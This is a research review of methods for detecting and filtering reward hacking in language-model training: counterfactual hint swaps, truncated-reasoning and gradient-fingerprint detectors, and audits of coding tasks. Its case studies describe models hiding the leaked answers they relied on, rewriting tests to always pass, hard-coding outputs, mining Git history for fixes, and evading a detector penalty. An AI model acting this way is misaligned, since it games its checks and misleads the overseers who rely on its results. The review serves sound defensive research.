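A grader that reads the reasoning misses a shortcut that leaves no sign in the text. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics problems whose numbers gave away the answer. Wang and colleagues later reused this setup for their gradient-based detector, GRIFT. One problem asks how many ways seven books can be arranged on a shelf under certain conditions, and the answer is 48. The model described a sensible method, then wrote 2! × 2! × 3! × 4 = 48. The product is actually 96, and the model never mentioned the leaked answer.

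A program that reruns the arithmetic would catch this slip, but other cases are harder to detect. In one, the model had to count certain triangles in a cube. It worked out a wrong result, then switched to the leaked answer, 24, near the end. To a reader, the switch looks like the model correcting its own mistake.

Models often leave out of their reasoning what influenced their answers, even without training on leaked answers. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) added hints to multiple-choice questions and tested 12 open-weight models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. When a hint changed the answer, models acknowledged it in their reasoning between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. Training on exploitable tasks seems to make this much worse. Young cites work by Chen and colleagues in which models learned to use hints through reinforcement learning but mentioned them less than 2%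 of the time.

Joshi's group, which built the TRACE detector, found that a judge model with 72 billion parameters was not much better than one with 14 billion, and that shortcuts were harder to catch in stronger policies. The judge did better when the shortcut required some calculation. If the prompt leaked "3×3+3" instead of "12", the model had to work out the answer, and it wrote the calculation down.

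### Changing the hint

A counterfactual test changes the suspected shortcut and checks whether the answer changes with it. For a leaked answer, the steps are:

1. Run the policy on the prompt with the correct answer leaked, and keep the rollout if it passes.
2. Replace the leaked answer with a wrong one and run the policy again.
3. If the policy still gives the right answer, label the rollout sound. If it now fails, label it a hack.

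TRACE uses a wrong hint instead of deleting the hint because this is a stricter test. A policy that has learned to copy the hint will copy the wrong answer even on a problem it could have solved.

Testing for shortcuts is simpler when they exploit a flawed verifier. In another experiment, the verifier accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer, and models learned to put a minus sign in front of their result. The researchers detected this by rescoring the same rollouts with a correct verifier.

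With a leaked answer, the test compares two different rollouts, so chance affects the label. Suppose a policy ignores the hint and solves a problem 70% of the time. A single rerun would mislabel a sound rollout as a hack 30% of the time. With four reruns and only one success required, that error rate falls below 1%.

The test also requires developers to know the shortcut. If they know that the problem number contains the answer, they can simply delete the number from the prompt. Counterfactual tests are therefore most useful for producing reliable labels, which researchers can use to check detectors that don't require knowledge of the shortcut.

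The same idea could fill the gap that overlap filters leave in video tasks. A developer could replace the model's cropped clip with one that shows a different answer. A grounded model should change its answer, so an unchanged answer would suggest that the model had already settled on it before seeing the clip.

Lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions involve no hint, so swapping hints can't detect them. In the GRIFT work, GPT-5 judged whether the reasoning was sound on AR-LSAT, a set of logic questions. Its labels have the same weaknesses as those of any judge that reads text.

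### Cutting the reasoning short

TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation) relies on the idea that a shortcut usually takes less work than doing the task. A model that copies the answer could give it at once, and the reasoning it then writes does not help it reach the answer.

To score a rollout, the researchers cut its reasoning at several points, such as after 20% and 40% of its length. At each point they append the markers that end the reasoning and begin the answer, which forces the model to answer immediately. For mathematics, they sample five answers per cut and record the share that passes the verifier. For code, they generate one program and record the share of tests it passes. The score is the area under the curve of this pass rate plotted against the share of reasoning kept.

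The table shows two made-up rollouts, with the mean of five cuts as an approximation of the area.

| Rollout | 20% kept | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the problem | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.36 |
| Copies the answer | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.96 |

A rollout counts as a hack if it scores above the average for the policy before reinforcement learning. This threshold assumes that the initial policy did not already use the shortcut.

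Like TRACE, Yu and colleagues' measure of causal importance cuts reasoning short, but it tests whether the model has settled on its final answer, while TRACE tests whether the model could already earn the reward. The difference matters for the minus-sign exploit, where the forced answers varied but passed from the start because they were consistently negative.

#### How well TRACE detects hacks

The TRACE team tested models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They report F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision (the share of flagged rollouts that are hacks) and recall (the share of hacks that are flagged). In one experiment, a 3-billion-parameter model had trained on leaked answers, and the detector had to pick out its hacks from rollouts with and without leaks. TRACE reached an F1 of nearly 1.0 in mathematics, compared with about 0.7 for the 72-billion-parameter judge. On code, TRACE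 reached 0.6, while a 32-billion-parameter judge scored below 0.1.

The GRIFT team got much lower figures for TRACE on the same mathematics task, at most 0.53 in the early steps of training. Timing probably explains much of the gap. Measurements in the TRACE experiment began only once the hacking model earned more reward than a model trained without the leak, whereas those in the GRIFT experiment began at step 5, when the policy was still learning to copy. The early figures matter more for a filter because developers would want to collect rollouts before hacks become dominant.

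TRACE may also help developers find shortcuts they do not know about. When asked what distinguished two groups of rollouts sorted by score, a language model correctly identified the leaked problem number. However, it had been told in the prompt that hacking cases typically have hints at the beginning of the question, so this result is only weak evidence that the method can uncover unknown shortcuts.

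#### Early answers without a shortcut

A model can also produce the correct answer early because the question is easy. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied this in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). They forced the models to answer early and also trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to predict the final answer.

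On MMLU-Redux, a set of questions that mostly test recall, both methods could often predict the answer from the start, long before the text revealed it, even though no leak was involved. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or higher throughout. On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond, predictions started close to chance and improved gradually as the reasoning went on. Larger models in the DeepSeek-R1 family tended to settle earlier.

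A fixed TRACE threshold could therefore discard many honest rollouts when a strong model answers easy questions. Reinforcement learning worsens this if it teaches a model to keep writing after it has finished, because the extra text makes the answer appear proportionally earlier in the response. The TRACE team suggest measuring this effect on clean questions and adjusting the threshold. They also warn that the method suits tasks that need written reasoning, and that models rely less on such reasoning after training on multiple-choice questions.

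In *Self-Commitment Latency*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed the need for a verifier by comparing each forced answer with the model's own final answer. They gave a 3-billion-parameter model 50 grade-school problems, with and without the words "Hint: the answer is" followed by the answer. The model committed to its answer after a median of 3% of its reasoning with the hint and 73% without it. In a random pair of one hinted and one unhinted rollout, commitment came later in the unhinted one about 88% of the time.

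This variant adds little to a filter, since the rollouts that reach it have usually matched the reference answer already.

Some shortcuts are also slow. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) describes models that guess candidate answers to science questions and check them instead of deriving a solution. It conjectures that rewarding correct final answers encourages this, because guessing and checking always beats giving up. A model that tests ten candidates before one fits would find its answer late, so TRACE would tend to score its reasoning as honest.

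### Comparing the gradients of rollouts

GRIFT (Gradient Fingerprint) examines the direction in which training on a rollout would push the model's parameters. This direction comes from the gradient of the ordinary SFT loss, the negative log-probability of the rollout's tokens. The method is based on the hypothesis that copying an answer and working it out involve different internal computation, and that this difference appears in the gradients even when the two texts read alike.

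A full gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters, so the method first shrinks it:

1. Compare the activations of neighbouring layers, and select the five layers whose activations differ most from those of the layer before.
2. Attach LoRA adapters to these layers. An adapter is a pair of small matrices whose product is added to a frozen weight matrix.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss for the adapters only.
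4. Multiply the gradient by a fixed random matrix, which compresses it to 1,024 numbers but roughly preserves the distances between rollouts.
5. Scale the result to length 1. This is the fingerprint.

Selecting five layers made the process 3.6 times faster than using adapters in every layer. It also raised the detection F1 on AR-LSAT from 0.79 to 0.83 at step 10.

The k-means algorithm then sorts the fingerprints into two groups, so that each fingerprint lies close to the centre of its group. To label the groups, an expert reads the 16 rollouts nearest each centre and marks each rollout as a hack or sound work. GPT-5.3 did this in place of an expert, without being told what the shortcut was. The group with more sound examples becomes the sound group.

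With $d^{+}$ and $d^{-}$ for the squared distances from a fingerprint to the centres of the sound group and the hacking group, a rollout's hacking score is

$$S=\frac{e^{-d^{-}}}{e^{-d^{+}}+e^{-d^{-}}}.$$

A rollout halfway between the centres scores 0.5. One with $d^{+}=1.0$ and $d^{-}=0.6$ is closer to the hacking group and scores 0.60.

The labelling step uses a text judge, the kind of grader that plausible reasoning can fool. It can still work because the judge only has to decide which group is worse, and its errors partly cancel over 16 examples. In the coding experiment, the judge was clearly too lenient. It approved 94% to 100% of the examples in the better group, while counterfactual tests found that only 55% to 59% were sound. But the other group scored far worse on both measures, so the judge still identified the worse group correctly.

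#### Detection results

| Task | GRIFT | TRACE | Judge reading the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR-LSAT | about 0.80 | about 0.60 | about 0.40 |
| Code | about 0.80 | about 0.60 | about 0.10 |
| BigMath, early steps | 0.67–0.77 | at most 0.53 | at most 0.43 |

These are F1 scores. The comparison slightly favours GRIFT, since TRACE and the judge get no labelled examples.

GRIFT also outperformed two simpler methods on BigMath at step 10. Its F1 was 0.76, compared with 0.66 for grouping rollouts by the activations of the same five layers and 0.58 for grouping them by a text embedding. Hacks and sound rollouts had similar lengths and gradient sizes, so the fingerprints were capturing more than length or gradient size.

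#### When hacks take over

At step 20 on BigMath, when 92% of rollouts were hacks, GRIFT's F1 fell to 0.16. K-means tends to form groups of similar size, so if 920 of 1,000 rollouts are hacks, an even split puts several hundred of them in the same group as the 80 sound ones. In counterfactual tests, 82% of rollouts in the better group were sound at step 10, but only 47% were at step 20. On AR-LSAT, a third cluster of fingerprints had appeared by step 25, so two groups could not represent them well.

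The team argue that late detection matters less because developers can step in early. But developers who do not know about a shortcut may not realize when to step in, since the training reward keeps rising. The method is most likely to fail on rollouts collected from the end of a run.

### Re-training on the filtered rollouts

To test GRIFT as a filter, the team trained models by reinforcement learning on tasks with a shortcut and stopped before hacks dominated, at step 10 for BigMath and step 20 for code. They used that checkpoint to sample responses to the whole training set and kept those with correct answers. They then chose a subset with GRIFT, with TRACE or at random, and trained the same checkpoint on it with SFT. Choosing at random is equivalent to using an outcome filter alone.

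True accuracy is the share of test problems on which the model passes the counterfactual test. The table also gives accuracy when the prompt leaks the correct answer.

| Model | BigMath, true | BigMath, with leak | Code, true | Code, with leak | AR-LSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the shortcut | 48.4 | – | 36.5 | – | – |
| Reinforcement learning continued | 5.7 | 67.9 | 16.2 | 81.9 | 44.3 |
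| Starting checkpoint | 30.5 | 42.0 | 19.6 | 49.5 | 45.6 |
| SFT on random correct rollouts | 32.0 | 45.8 | 15.9 | 54.6 | 48.3 |
| SFT on rollouts chosen by TRACE | 35.0 | 47.1 | 15.4 | 67.2 | 50.4 |
| SFT on rollouts chosen by GRIFT | 37.1 | 45.7 | 23.3 | 32.8 | 53.5 |

AR-LSAT has no leak to remove, so it has no version trained without the shortcut.

GRIFT came first on all three tasks. It recovered about 37% of the gap between the starting checkpoint and clean training on BigMath, and about 22% on code. The test sets are small, at 440, 271 and 230 problems, and so are some of GRIFT's leads. It beat TRACE by about nine problems on BigMath and about seven on AR-LSAT, so either lead could be chance. Its lead over random selection on code is more convincing, at 20 problems out of 271.

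The clearest effect is on how much the coding model depended on the leak. Accuracy with the leak minus true accuracy gives the share of problems the model got right only because of the leak. That share was 30% at the starting checkpoint. It rose to 39% after SFT on random correct rollouts and to 52% after SFT on TRACE's selection, but fell to under 10% with GRIFT.

Re-training on correct rollouts without a good filter therefore made the coding model worse, while on BigMath it helped slightly. The difference may come from the starting checkpoints, where 73% of the BigMath test answers that passed with the leak also passed the counterfactual test, compared with only 40% on code. If the training rollouts were similar, a random selection of correct programs was mostly copies, and SFT taught the model to copy.

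On BigMath, 88% of the rollouts that GRIFT kept passed the counterfactual test, compared with 71% for TRACE. TRACE's figure was close to the estimated 73% for unfiltered successes, which fits its poor detection scores early in training. The other 12% of GRIFT's selection were hacks, and the resulting model was still 11 points behind clean training. Those hacks and the reinforcement learning with leaked answers before filtering may each explain part of the gap.

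The experiment used Qwen2.5-3B for BigMath and code, and Qwen3-4B for AR-LSAT. The researchers planted the leaks in a uniform format, which may make them easier to separate than the varied shortcuts in real data. AR-LSAT is the more natural case, and the gain there is encouraging because it is measured on answers to new questions rather than on the judge's labels.

### Removing rewards from reasoning written for show

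*Drop the Act* (Parekh and Goyal, 2026) introduces ProFIL (Probe-Filtered Reinforcement Learning), which filters rollouts during reinforcement learning. The method targets reasoning that continues after the model could already give the right answer.

The researchers first force a base model to answer after every step of its rollouts. They define the commitment point as the first step where the forced answer is correct, and count every later step as performative. They then train a probe to recognise performative steps from the base model's activations at two layers, and freeze the probe.

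During reinforcement learning, the policy writes a rollout, and a frozen copy of the base model processes the same text. The probe reads the copy's activations and assigns each step a probability of being performative. If the mean probability $\bar p$ reaches a threshold $\tau$, the rollout gets no reward and no advantage:

$$\tilde r=\mathbf{1}[\bar p<\tau]\,r,\qquad \hat A=\mathbf{1}[\bar p<\tau]\,\frac{\tilde r-\operatorname{mean}(\tilde r)}{\operatorname{std}(\tilde r)}.$$

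Suppose four of eight rollouts are correct and the probe flags two of those four. Plain GRPO would give each correct rollout an advantage of +1 and each incorrect one −1. With the filter, only two rewards of 1 remain, so the two unflagged correct rollouts get +1.73 and the unflagged incorrect ones get −0.58. The flagged rollouts get 0, so the policy learns neither to imitate nor to avoid them.

| Task | Performative rate, GRPO | Performative rate, ProFIL | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, ProFIL |
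|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.6% | 0.0% | 77.8% | 83.0% |
| LiveCodeBench | 26.7% | 7.6% | 21.4% | 18.3% |
| Tool use | 52.7% | 46.8% | 52.9% | 55.9% |
| MMLU-Redux | 1.6% | 0.8% | 62.4% | 62.4% |

The large reduction on LiveCodeBench is the most informative result, since the fall to zero on GSM8K amounts to only three rollouts out of 500. These rates come from the same probe that shaped the training, but a separate check by GPT-4.1 also found an improvement, rating 49 of 100 LiveCodeBench rollouts as faithful under GRPO and 73 of 100 under ProFIL. Brevity alone does not explain the result, because a length penalty made rollouts shorter but more performative.

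ProFIL's effect on LiveCodeBench accuracy is unclear. The table shows results from the final checkpoints, where the model trained with ProFIL solved four fewer of the 131 problems. Parekh and Goyal emphasise the best validation score during training, which was 37% with ProFIL and 30% without it. They trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, with one run per condition.

ProFIL is poorly suited to filtering out ungrounded successes. A model that solves a problem and then explains the solution twice counts as performative, even though its answer is sound. On LiveCodeBench, about 33% of the most performative third of the baseline's rollouts were correct, compared with about 9% of the least performative third. Removing the most performative rollouts from an SFT corpus would thus discard many of the problems that the model handles best. Conversely, a model that copies a leaked answer in a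 single line would get a performative share of zero, because forced answering would put its commitment point at that line, leaving no later steps to flag.

### Larger models and repeated use

The two very large models in *Reasoning Theater* had no planted shortcut, so those experiments show how often such models reach an answer early without one, but not how well a detector finds hacks at that scale. The largest model that the TRACE team trained to hack had 14 billion parameters.

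Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, trained a detector on the activations that Qwen3-8B produces while it writes code, and repeated part of the work with Qwen3-14B. Unlike GRIFT, their detector learned from more than 130,000 labelled rollouts. One version averages the eight highest token scores in a rollout. Among rollouts that passed the visible tests, the ones a filter would see, it scored a shortcut higher than an honest solution to the same problem 99.3% of the time. The prompts openly permitted shortcuts, which made them much more common than they would otherwise be.

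The same kind of detector also reduced cheating when used as a penalty during reinforcement learning. With the 14-billion-parameter model, 95.9% of passing solutions were cheats under plain GRPO, compared with 4.0% under a strong penalty. A weak penalty had almost no effect on the smaller model, because a detected cheat could still receive a higher reward than an honest failure.

But a detector that works in one environment may not work in another. On a different set of coding tasks, the version that averages eight scores fell to 63.4% (chance is 50%), while another version reached 91.7%. Jiang and colleagues conclude that developers have to measure how well a detector works in each new environment.

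Using a detector repeatedly can also train the policy to evade it. When the same researchers used a word-frequency classifier as the penalty, the policy stopped writing the comments that had revealed its cheating. The classifier then ranked cheats as less suspicious than honest solutions most of the time, and cheating returned to 46% of passing rollouts in training. The activation-based detector, which was not used during that run, still flagged 96% of those cheats. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports a similar problem with both penalties and filters, which kept detectable hacks to a minimum in its experiments but left a high rate of hacks that the monitor could not detect.

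## Removing test exploits from coding rollouts

In coding tasks, the verifier is usually a set of tests, and the agent often works in the same environment as the files those tests depend on. Many exploits therefore leave traces outside the written reasoning, such as an edited file or a suspicious command. Developers can search for these traces without interpreting the model's text or activations.

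### How a rollout passes without solving the task

The most direct exploit is to change the test. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models puzzles in which they had to combine numbers to make a target, such as 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. One model found no solution and rewrote the checking function so that it always returned True. Another instead changed the target to 175, which it could reach.

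A model can also hard-code the expected outputs. One program from the same experiments checked for the two lists used in the visible tests and returned the expected number for each, and 0 for any other input.

Collections such as SWE-bench and SWE-Gym ask coding agents to fix bugs that people have already fixed in open-source projects. The agent gets the bug report, called an issue, and the code from just before the fix. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that agents can cheat on such tasks by looking up newer versions of the code.

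*Arctic-SWE* (2026), a report on training coding agents for long tasks, describes training environments that each contained the project's full history in Git, a version-control system, including the fix. A single `git log --all` command could reveal it, even without network access. In one run with a 9-billion-parameter model, the share of rollouts that looked past the starting version rose from about 5% at step 10 to 99% by step 200. Looking ahead added 0.30 to mean reward. Discarding every rollout that looked ahead would have left almost none from the end of that run.

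Leftover copies of the code can leak the fix too. *Maco-RL* (2026), which trains agents on a mixture of tasks, reports that a model copied a finished implementation from a build directory. In another task, a model recovered the code it was supposed to write from a parallel source directory.

Finally, a faulty patch can pass because the tests do not cover its fault. In one task from the pandas data library, a patch passed every test but ignored one of the function's arguments. This can happen without the agent cheating, so there may be no suspicious command or edit to find.

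### Protecting the tests and hiding the fix

Developers can stop most test tampering by restoring the test files before scoring. *FrogNano* (2026), a report on a small coding agent, describes a grading program that discards the agent's changes to test files, adds hidden tests and then runs them. Editing a file that the program replaces cannot change the score, although it may show what the agent was attempting. A filter should treat edits to any other test file as far more serious because they can change the score.

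Developers can hide the fix by deleting the later part of the Git history. The protocol in *One to More, More to One* (2026) removes other branches, later version tags and objects that no remaining branch refers to. It keeps earlier tags because some projects need them to build. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) disabled Git commands altogether after its agent used them to find the reference fix. This is harder to get around, but it also removes a normal debugging tool. The same agent had downloaded source code from GitHub, which cleaning the local history does not prevent.

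A list of known leaks is unlikely to be complete. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) used a separate agent to search its prepared environments for remaining leaks. The agent found many exploits that the cleanup had missed and that had not been observed during training. Standard benchmarks also need checking. *Arctic-SWE* describes SWE-bench Verified as free of future Git history, but *Maco-RL* reports that a model read a fix from Git on a SWE-bench task. The two papers may have used different copies of the environment.

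If the rollouts already exist, developers have to search them for signs of a leak. *One to More, More to One* scans whole rollouts for any point where the agent searched for the project's repository, downloaded its code or accessed the exact identifier of the commit (saved change) that fixed the bug. The identifier is a precise signal because an agent has no ordinary reason to open that commit.

Broader rules cause more false positives. Reading earlier commits is a routine way to find out when a bug appeared, and *FrogNano* reports that its judge's false positives came most often from confusing past commits with future ones. In a borderline example from *The Verification Horizon* (2026), an agent searched the history for the number of a pull request (a proposed code change) connected to the bug. The search could have leaked the fix only if the history included it.

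### Held-out tests, diffs and judges

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) compared three ways to detect exploits. They gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems, along with a test script and test cases that the agents could read and edit. They also held back 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten. A program that hard-codes the visible answers should fail these hidden tests.

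Nine problems had faulty tests. On the other 145, Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, passed the visible tests 70 times. The table sorts those 70 solutions, with counts calculated from the published percentages. A heuristic solution works for many inputs without solving the general problem, for example by returning 0 whenever the input is large.

| Type of solution | Passed the held-out tests | Failed a held-out test |
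|---|---|---|
| Legitimate attempt | 61 | 2 |
| Heuristic | 3 | 3 |
| Hard-coded | 0 | 1 |

An outcome filter that used only the visible tests would keep all 70 solutions, of which 10% are hard-coded or heuristic. Adding the held-out tests leaves 64, of which 3 (about 5%) are heuristic. The researchers count the two legitimate solutions that failed the held-out tests as false alarms because neither involved cheating. For a training filter, rejecting them is mostly correct, because such programs either miss an edge case or run too slowly. The three remaining heuristic solutions exploited gaps that the visible and held-out tests shared, as expected when both sets come from the same pool.

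A diff, which lists every change to a file, reliably detects tampering but does not show whether the solution is wrong. Google's Gemini CLI deleted or edited the test script a few times, and its solution was correct each time. It seems to have learned to clean up files after finishing a task. A filter that drops every rollout with a changed test file would have discarded these correct solutions, though a developer may not want a model to learn to delete tests.

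The third method was a judge model that read the problem and the final program. GPT-5, used as the judge, raised one false alarm on the problems with sound tests and had no known misses. It did much better than the judges in the TRACE experiments did on code, probably because a hard-coded answer is easy to see in a program. But the data included only 12 confirmed exploits, and people checked only a sample of the solutions that no detector had flagged, so some exploits that every method missed may have gone unnoticed.

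The tasks in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) contain planted exploits that a program can detect, so no judge is needed. Developers could plant similar exploits in training tasks and drop every rollout that uses one. This would reliably label the use of planted exploits but miss any exploits the developers did not think of.

The number of exploits a filter has to catch depends partly on which model generated the rollouts. In December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* listed how often 20 models cheated on ordinary agent tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. A news report on the same results, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), gives 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.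 The rate in a training corpus could be higher or lower, depending on how easy its tasks are to exploit.

### Countdown-Code: training on data with 1.2% hacks

Khalifa and colleagues measured the effect of a small number of missed hacks. In their environment, a model receives one file with the number puzzle and another with the test, and returns edited versions of both. It earns the reward if the returned test passes. The researchers also check the answer against the original puzzle, so they can count hacks exactly.

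They first had OpenAI's o4-mini write solutions and kept every trace that passed the test, as an outcome filter would. This left 15,599 traces, of which about 190 (roughly 1.2%) were hacks. o4-mini cheated occasionally, when it could not find a real solution. The researchers fine-tuned several models on this data, then trained them further with GRPO on new puzzles, using only the exploitable reward.

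Without the fine-tuning, only two of the eight models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack during reinforcement learning. The other six got better at the puzzles. After fine-tuning on the o4-mini traces, several of those six also learned to hack. Their hacking rate was near zero when reinforcement learning began, but hacking became common within about 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B ended with a hacking rate of 96.3% when it always chose its most probable output and 85.0% when it sampled normally. Qwen3-8B took longer but also ended up hacking heavily.

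Because the starting rate was near zero, a test after SFT and before the next round of reinforcement learning would have found almost nothing wrong with Qwen2.5-7B.

Fine-tuning also affected which exploit the model used. Qwen2.5-7B overrode the test in almost every hack, as in the demonstrations. Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target number instead.

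The rate stayed low in some models, near zero throughout for Llama-3.1-8B and below 20% for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. The researchers suggest that differences in earlier training may explain this, but they did not test that explanation.

#### Changing the share of hacks

The researchers tested whether the resistant models had simply seen too few hacks. They built three datasets of 2,000 traces each, containing 5%, 10% and 20% hacks, by replacing clean traces with hacks. The table gives approximate hacking rates late in reinforcement learning.

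| Model | 5% hacks | 10% or 20% hacks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 80% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19% | 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 40% | 45–52% |

A higher share of hacks in the dataset made hacking start earlier, and in the two Qwen models it also led to a higher final hacking rate. Because the datasets were the same size, the amount of data cannot explain the difference. The largest share required 400 hacks, about twice as many as the original corpus contained, so some must have been repeats or new traces.

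Llama-3.2-3B stayed below 20% after fine-tuning on 15,599 traces that included roughly 190 hacks, but reached about 80% after fine-tuning on 2,000 traces that included 100. This suggests that the share of hacks matters more than their number, although the smaller dataset also meant much less fine-tuning overall. Khalifa and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work on data poisoning, which found that a roughly fixed number of bad examples was enough to poison a model, whatever the size of the dataset.

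Clean examples may also protect against hacking. Qwen2.5-3B hacked about 60% of the time after reinforcement learning alone, more often than after fine-tuning on any of the three mixtures. The figures come from different measurements, so the comparison is only suggestive.

#### Removing the hacks first

The researchers then removed every hack from the original data before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, and repeated the same reinforcement learning. Hacking stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than with any other remedy they tried. This shows that the hacks in the data caused the problem, since the clean traces taught the same format and kind of task.

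However, this filter could compare every answer with the original puzzle, so it made no mistakes. The experiments include no dataset with a share of hacks between zero and 1.2%, so they do not show how many hacks an imperfect filter can safely miss.

The cheating carried over to other tasks. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the researchers showed models a few of the tests and had a judge look for cheating among the solutions that passed them. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of cheats rose from 3% before any training to 38% after both stages. These models mostly hard-coded the visible answers, although they had learned to override the test on the puzzles. On harder LeetCode problems, the share reached 14%. The judge's agreement with human labels was moderate to substantial, so the rise on HumanEval is too large to be judging error alone.

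All the demonstrations came from o4-mini, not from the models being trained. When a pipeline re-trains a policy on its own rollouts, the policy already produces whatever hacks appear in the data. Training on those hacks might therefore change the policy less than training on another model's hacks would, at least in the first round. The closest evidence on a policy's own code is the GRIFT experiment, in which SFT on randomly chosen correct rollouts made the model depend more on a leaked answer.

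### The SWE-Gym audit: wrong patches and wrong tests

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2026) studied patches that pass tests without a deliberate exploit. It audited SWE-Gym, a collection of 2,438 software repair tasks. SWE-Gym's creators had checked only that each task's hidden tests fail on the original code and pass on the reference fix. Tests that meet this standard can still pass a wrong patch or fail a correct one.

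#### Wrong patches that pass

The researchers had Qwen3.5-9B attempt 512 of the audited tasks eight times each and collected 1,854 distinct patches that passed. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol then judged each patch without seeing the tests or the reference fix. A patch counted as a false positive only if both models judged it incorrect and a script confirmed that it broke something that used to work. The script had to give the same output on the original code and the reference fix but a different output on the patch.

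By this rule, 26.1% of the patches were false positives. Another 37.3% were undetermined because they did not meet the rule but at least one model did not label them as correct. Both models labeled the remaining 36.6% as correct. If those labels are right, the purity of an outcome filter on these patches would be between 37% and 74%.

The labels contain errors in both directions. Two of the researchers checked 15 of the false positives. One judged only 10 of them incorrect and the other only 12, so the true figure may be lower than 26.1%. The rule also misses patches that don't fully fix the problem but break nothing else.

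Wrong patches made up 19% to 36% of the passing patches at every level of difficulty. The simple formula for the ungrounded share predicts far fewer wrong passes on easy tasks because it treats them as blind guesses. But if the tests never check one of a function's arguments, almost any patch that mishandles that argument will pass. Restricting a corpus to easy tasks would therefore remove fewer of these errors than the formula suggests.

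#### Adding tests and removing faulty tasks

The researchers turned their confirmed counterexamples into 493 new tests for 143 tasks. They kept a new test only if it passed on the reference fix and on every passing patch they had not labelled a false positive. In a later sample of passing patches from training, the new tests caught 25% of the false positives. About half of the false positives in that sample came from tasks with no new tests.

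They also looked for tests that reject correct fixes. When one of the models suspected such a test, it wrote an alternative patch that followed the issue and ran the test on it. In one pandas task, the issue asked for a warning without specifying the wording, but the hidden test required two exact sentences, so a patch with a valid but differently worded warning failed. Of the 2,001 tasks judged, 55% had at least one test that rejected a reasonable fix. The researchers repaired some of these tasks by adding the missing requirement to the issue, and removed the rest.

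Finally, they trained Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO on different sets of 512 tasks and tested it on two benchmarks. Each result is the average of three runs.

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original, without tasks the base model never solved | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited | 62.6% | 56.2% |
| Audited, with the new tests | 62.6% | 57.3% |

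Training on the audited tasks gave scores 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on the two benchmarks than training on the original tasks. Scores from individual runs overlap on each benchmark, but when the benchmarks are averaged, every run on the audited tasks gained more than every run on the original tasks. Dropping the tasks that the base model never solved did not give the same benefit. Those tasks rarely produced any reward to learn from, so the harmful errors were in tasks that the model sometimes solved.

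The new tests against false positives made no detectable difference to these scores. They lowered the training reward on the affected tasks by about 13 points, but regrading the old policy's patches with the new tests lowered its reward by about as much, so the new policy had barely changed its behaviour to satisfy them.

All of these runs used GRPO, so they do not directly measure the effect on SFT data, though faulty tests would probably matter there too. In one task, an agent had to fix how a function returns long lists, but a hidden test also required the same change to a second function that the issue never mentioned. Thirty of 40 attempts failed only that test, and the one attempt that passed had also changed the second function. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning would discard those 30 attempts and train on the one that made the unrequested change.

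Faulty tests may also encourage cheating. On the nine *EvilGenie* problems with faulty tests, OpenAI's Codex hard-coded answers four times, and on the other 145 it did so once. When tests reject valid solutions, the rollouts that pass an outcome filter are more likely to be hacks.

### Why the two studies need not conflict

In Countdown-Code, 1.2% bad data led to almost total hacking, and removing that data prevented it. In the SWE-Gym audit, at least a quarter of the passing patches seemed to be wrong, yet catching some of them had no measurable effect. The two cases involved different kinds of error, which probably explains much of the difference in results.

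Overriding a test takes the same few lines of code on every puzzle and always earns the reward. A policy that learns it once can use it anywhere, and reinforcement learning favours it over a real attempt at the puzzle, which might fail. Wrong patches share no such method. One ignores an argument and another breaks a nearby function, so repeating a mistake on a different task would usually earn nothing. This difference could explain why the share of passing patches that the new SWE-Gym tests rejected stayed at about 19% throughout training, whereas the Git exploit in *Arctic-SWE* spread from 5% to 99% of rollouts.

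Khalifa and colleagues removed every hack, while the new SWE-Gym tests caught only a quarter of the false positives. In the later sample, 87 of 300 passing patches (29%) were false positives. Removing a quarter of those, or 22, would leave 65 false positives among 278 patches (23%). A policy trained on the stricter rewards would still have received many of its rewards for wrong patches.

The measurements also differ. The puzzle experiments checked every answer exactly, but SWE-bench relies on tests that also have gaps. If a model stopped writing wrong patches that pass these tests, its score might not change, because the benchmark already counted those patches as successes. Zhang and colleagues point this out and do not conclude that false positives are harmless. They also note that *Arctic-SWE* reports a benefit from stronger tests, based on single runs over 4,889 tasks whose tests had been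 too loose.

Neither study fine-tuned a model on a corpus of wrong but passing patches. SFT gives every kept rollout full weight, so these patches could have a larger effect than under GRPO. A developer with a limited budget still has good reason to remove repeatable exploits first, even if they are much rarer than incomplete fixes.

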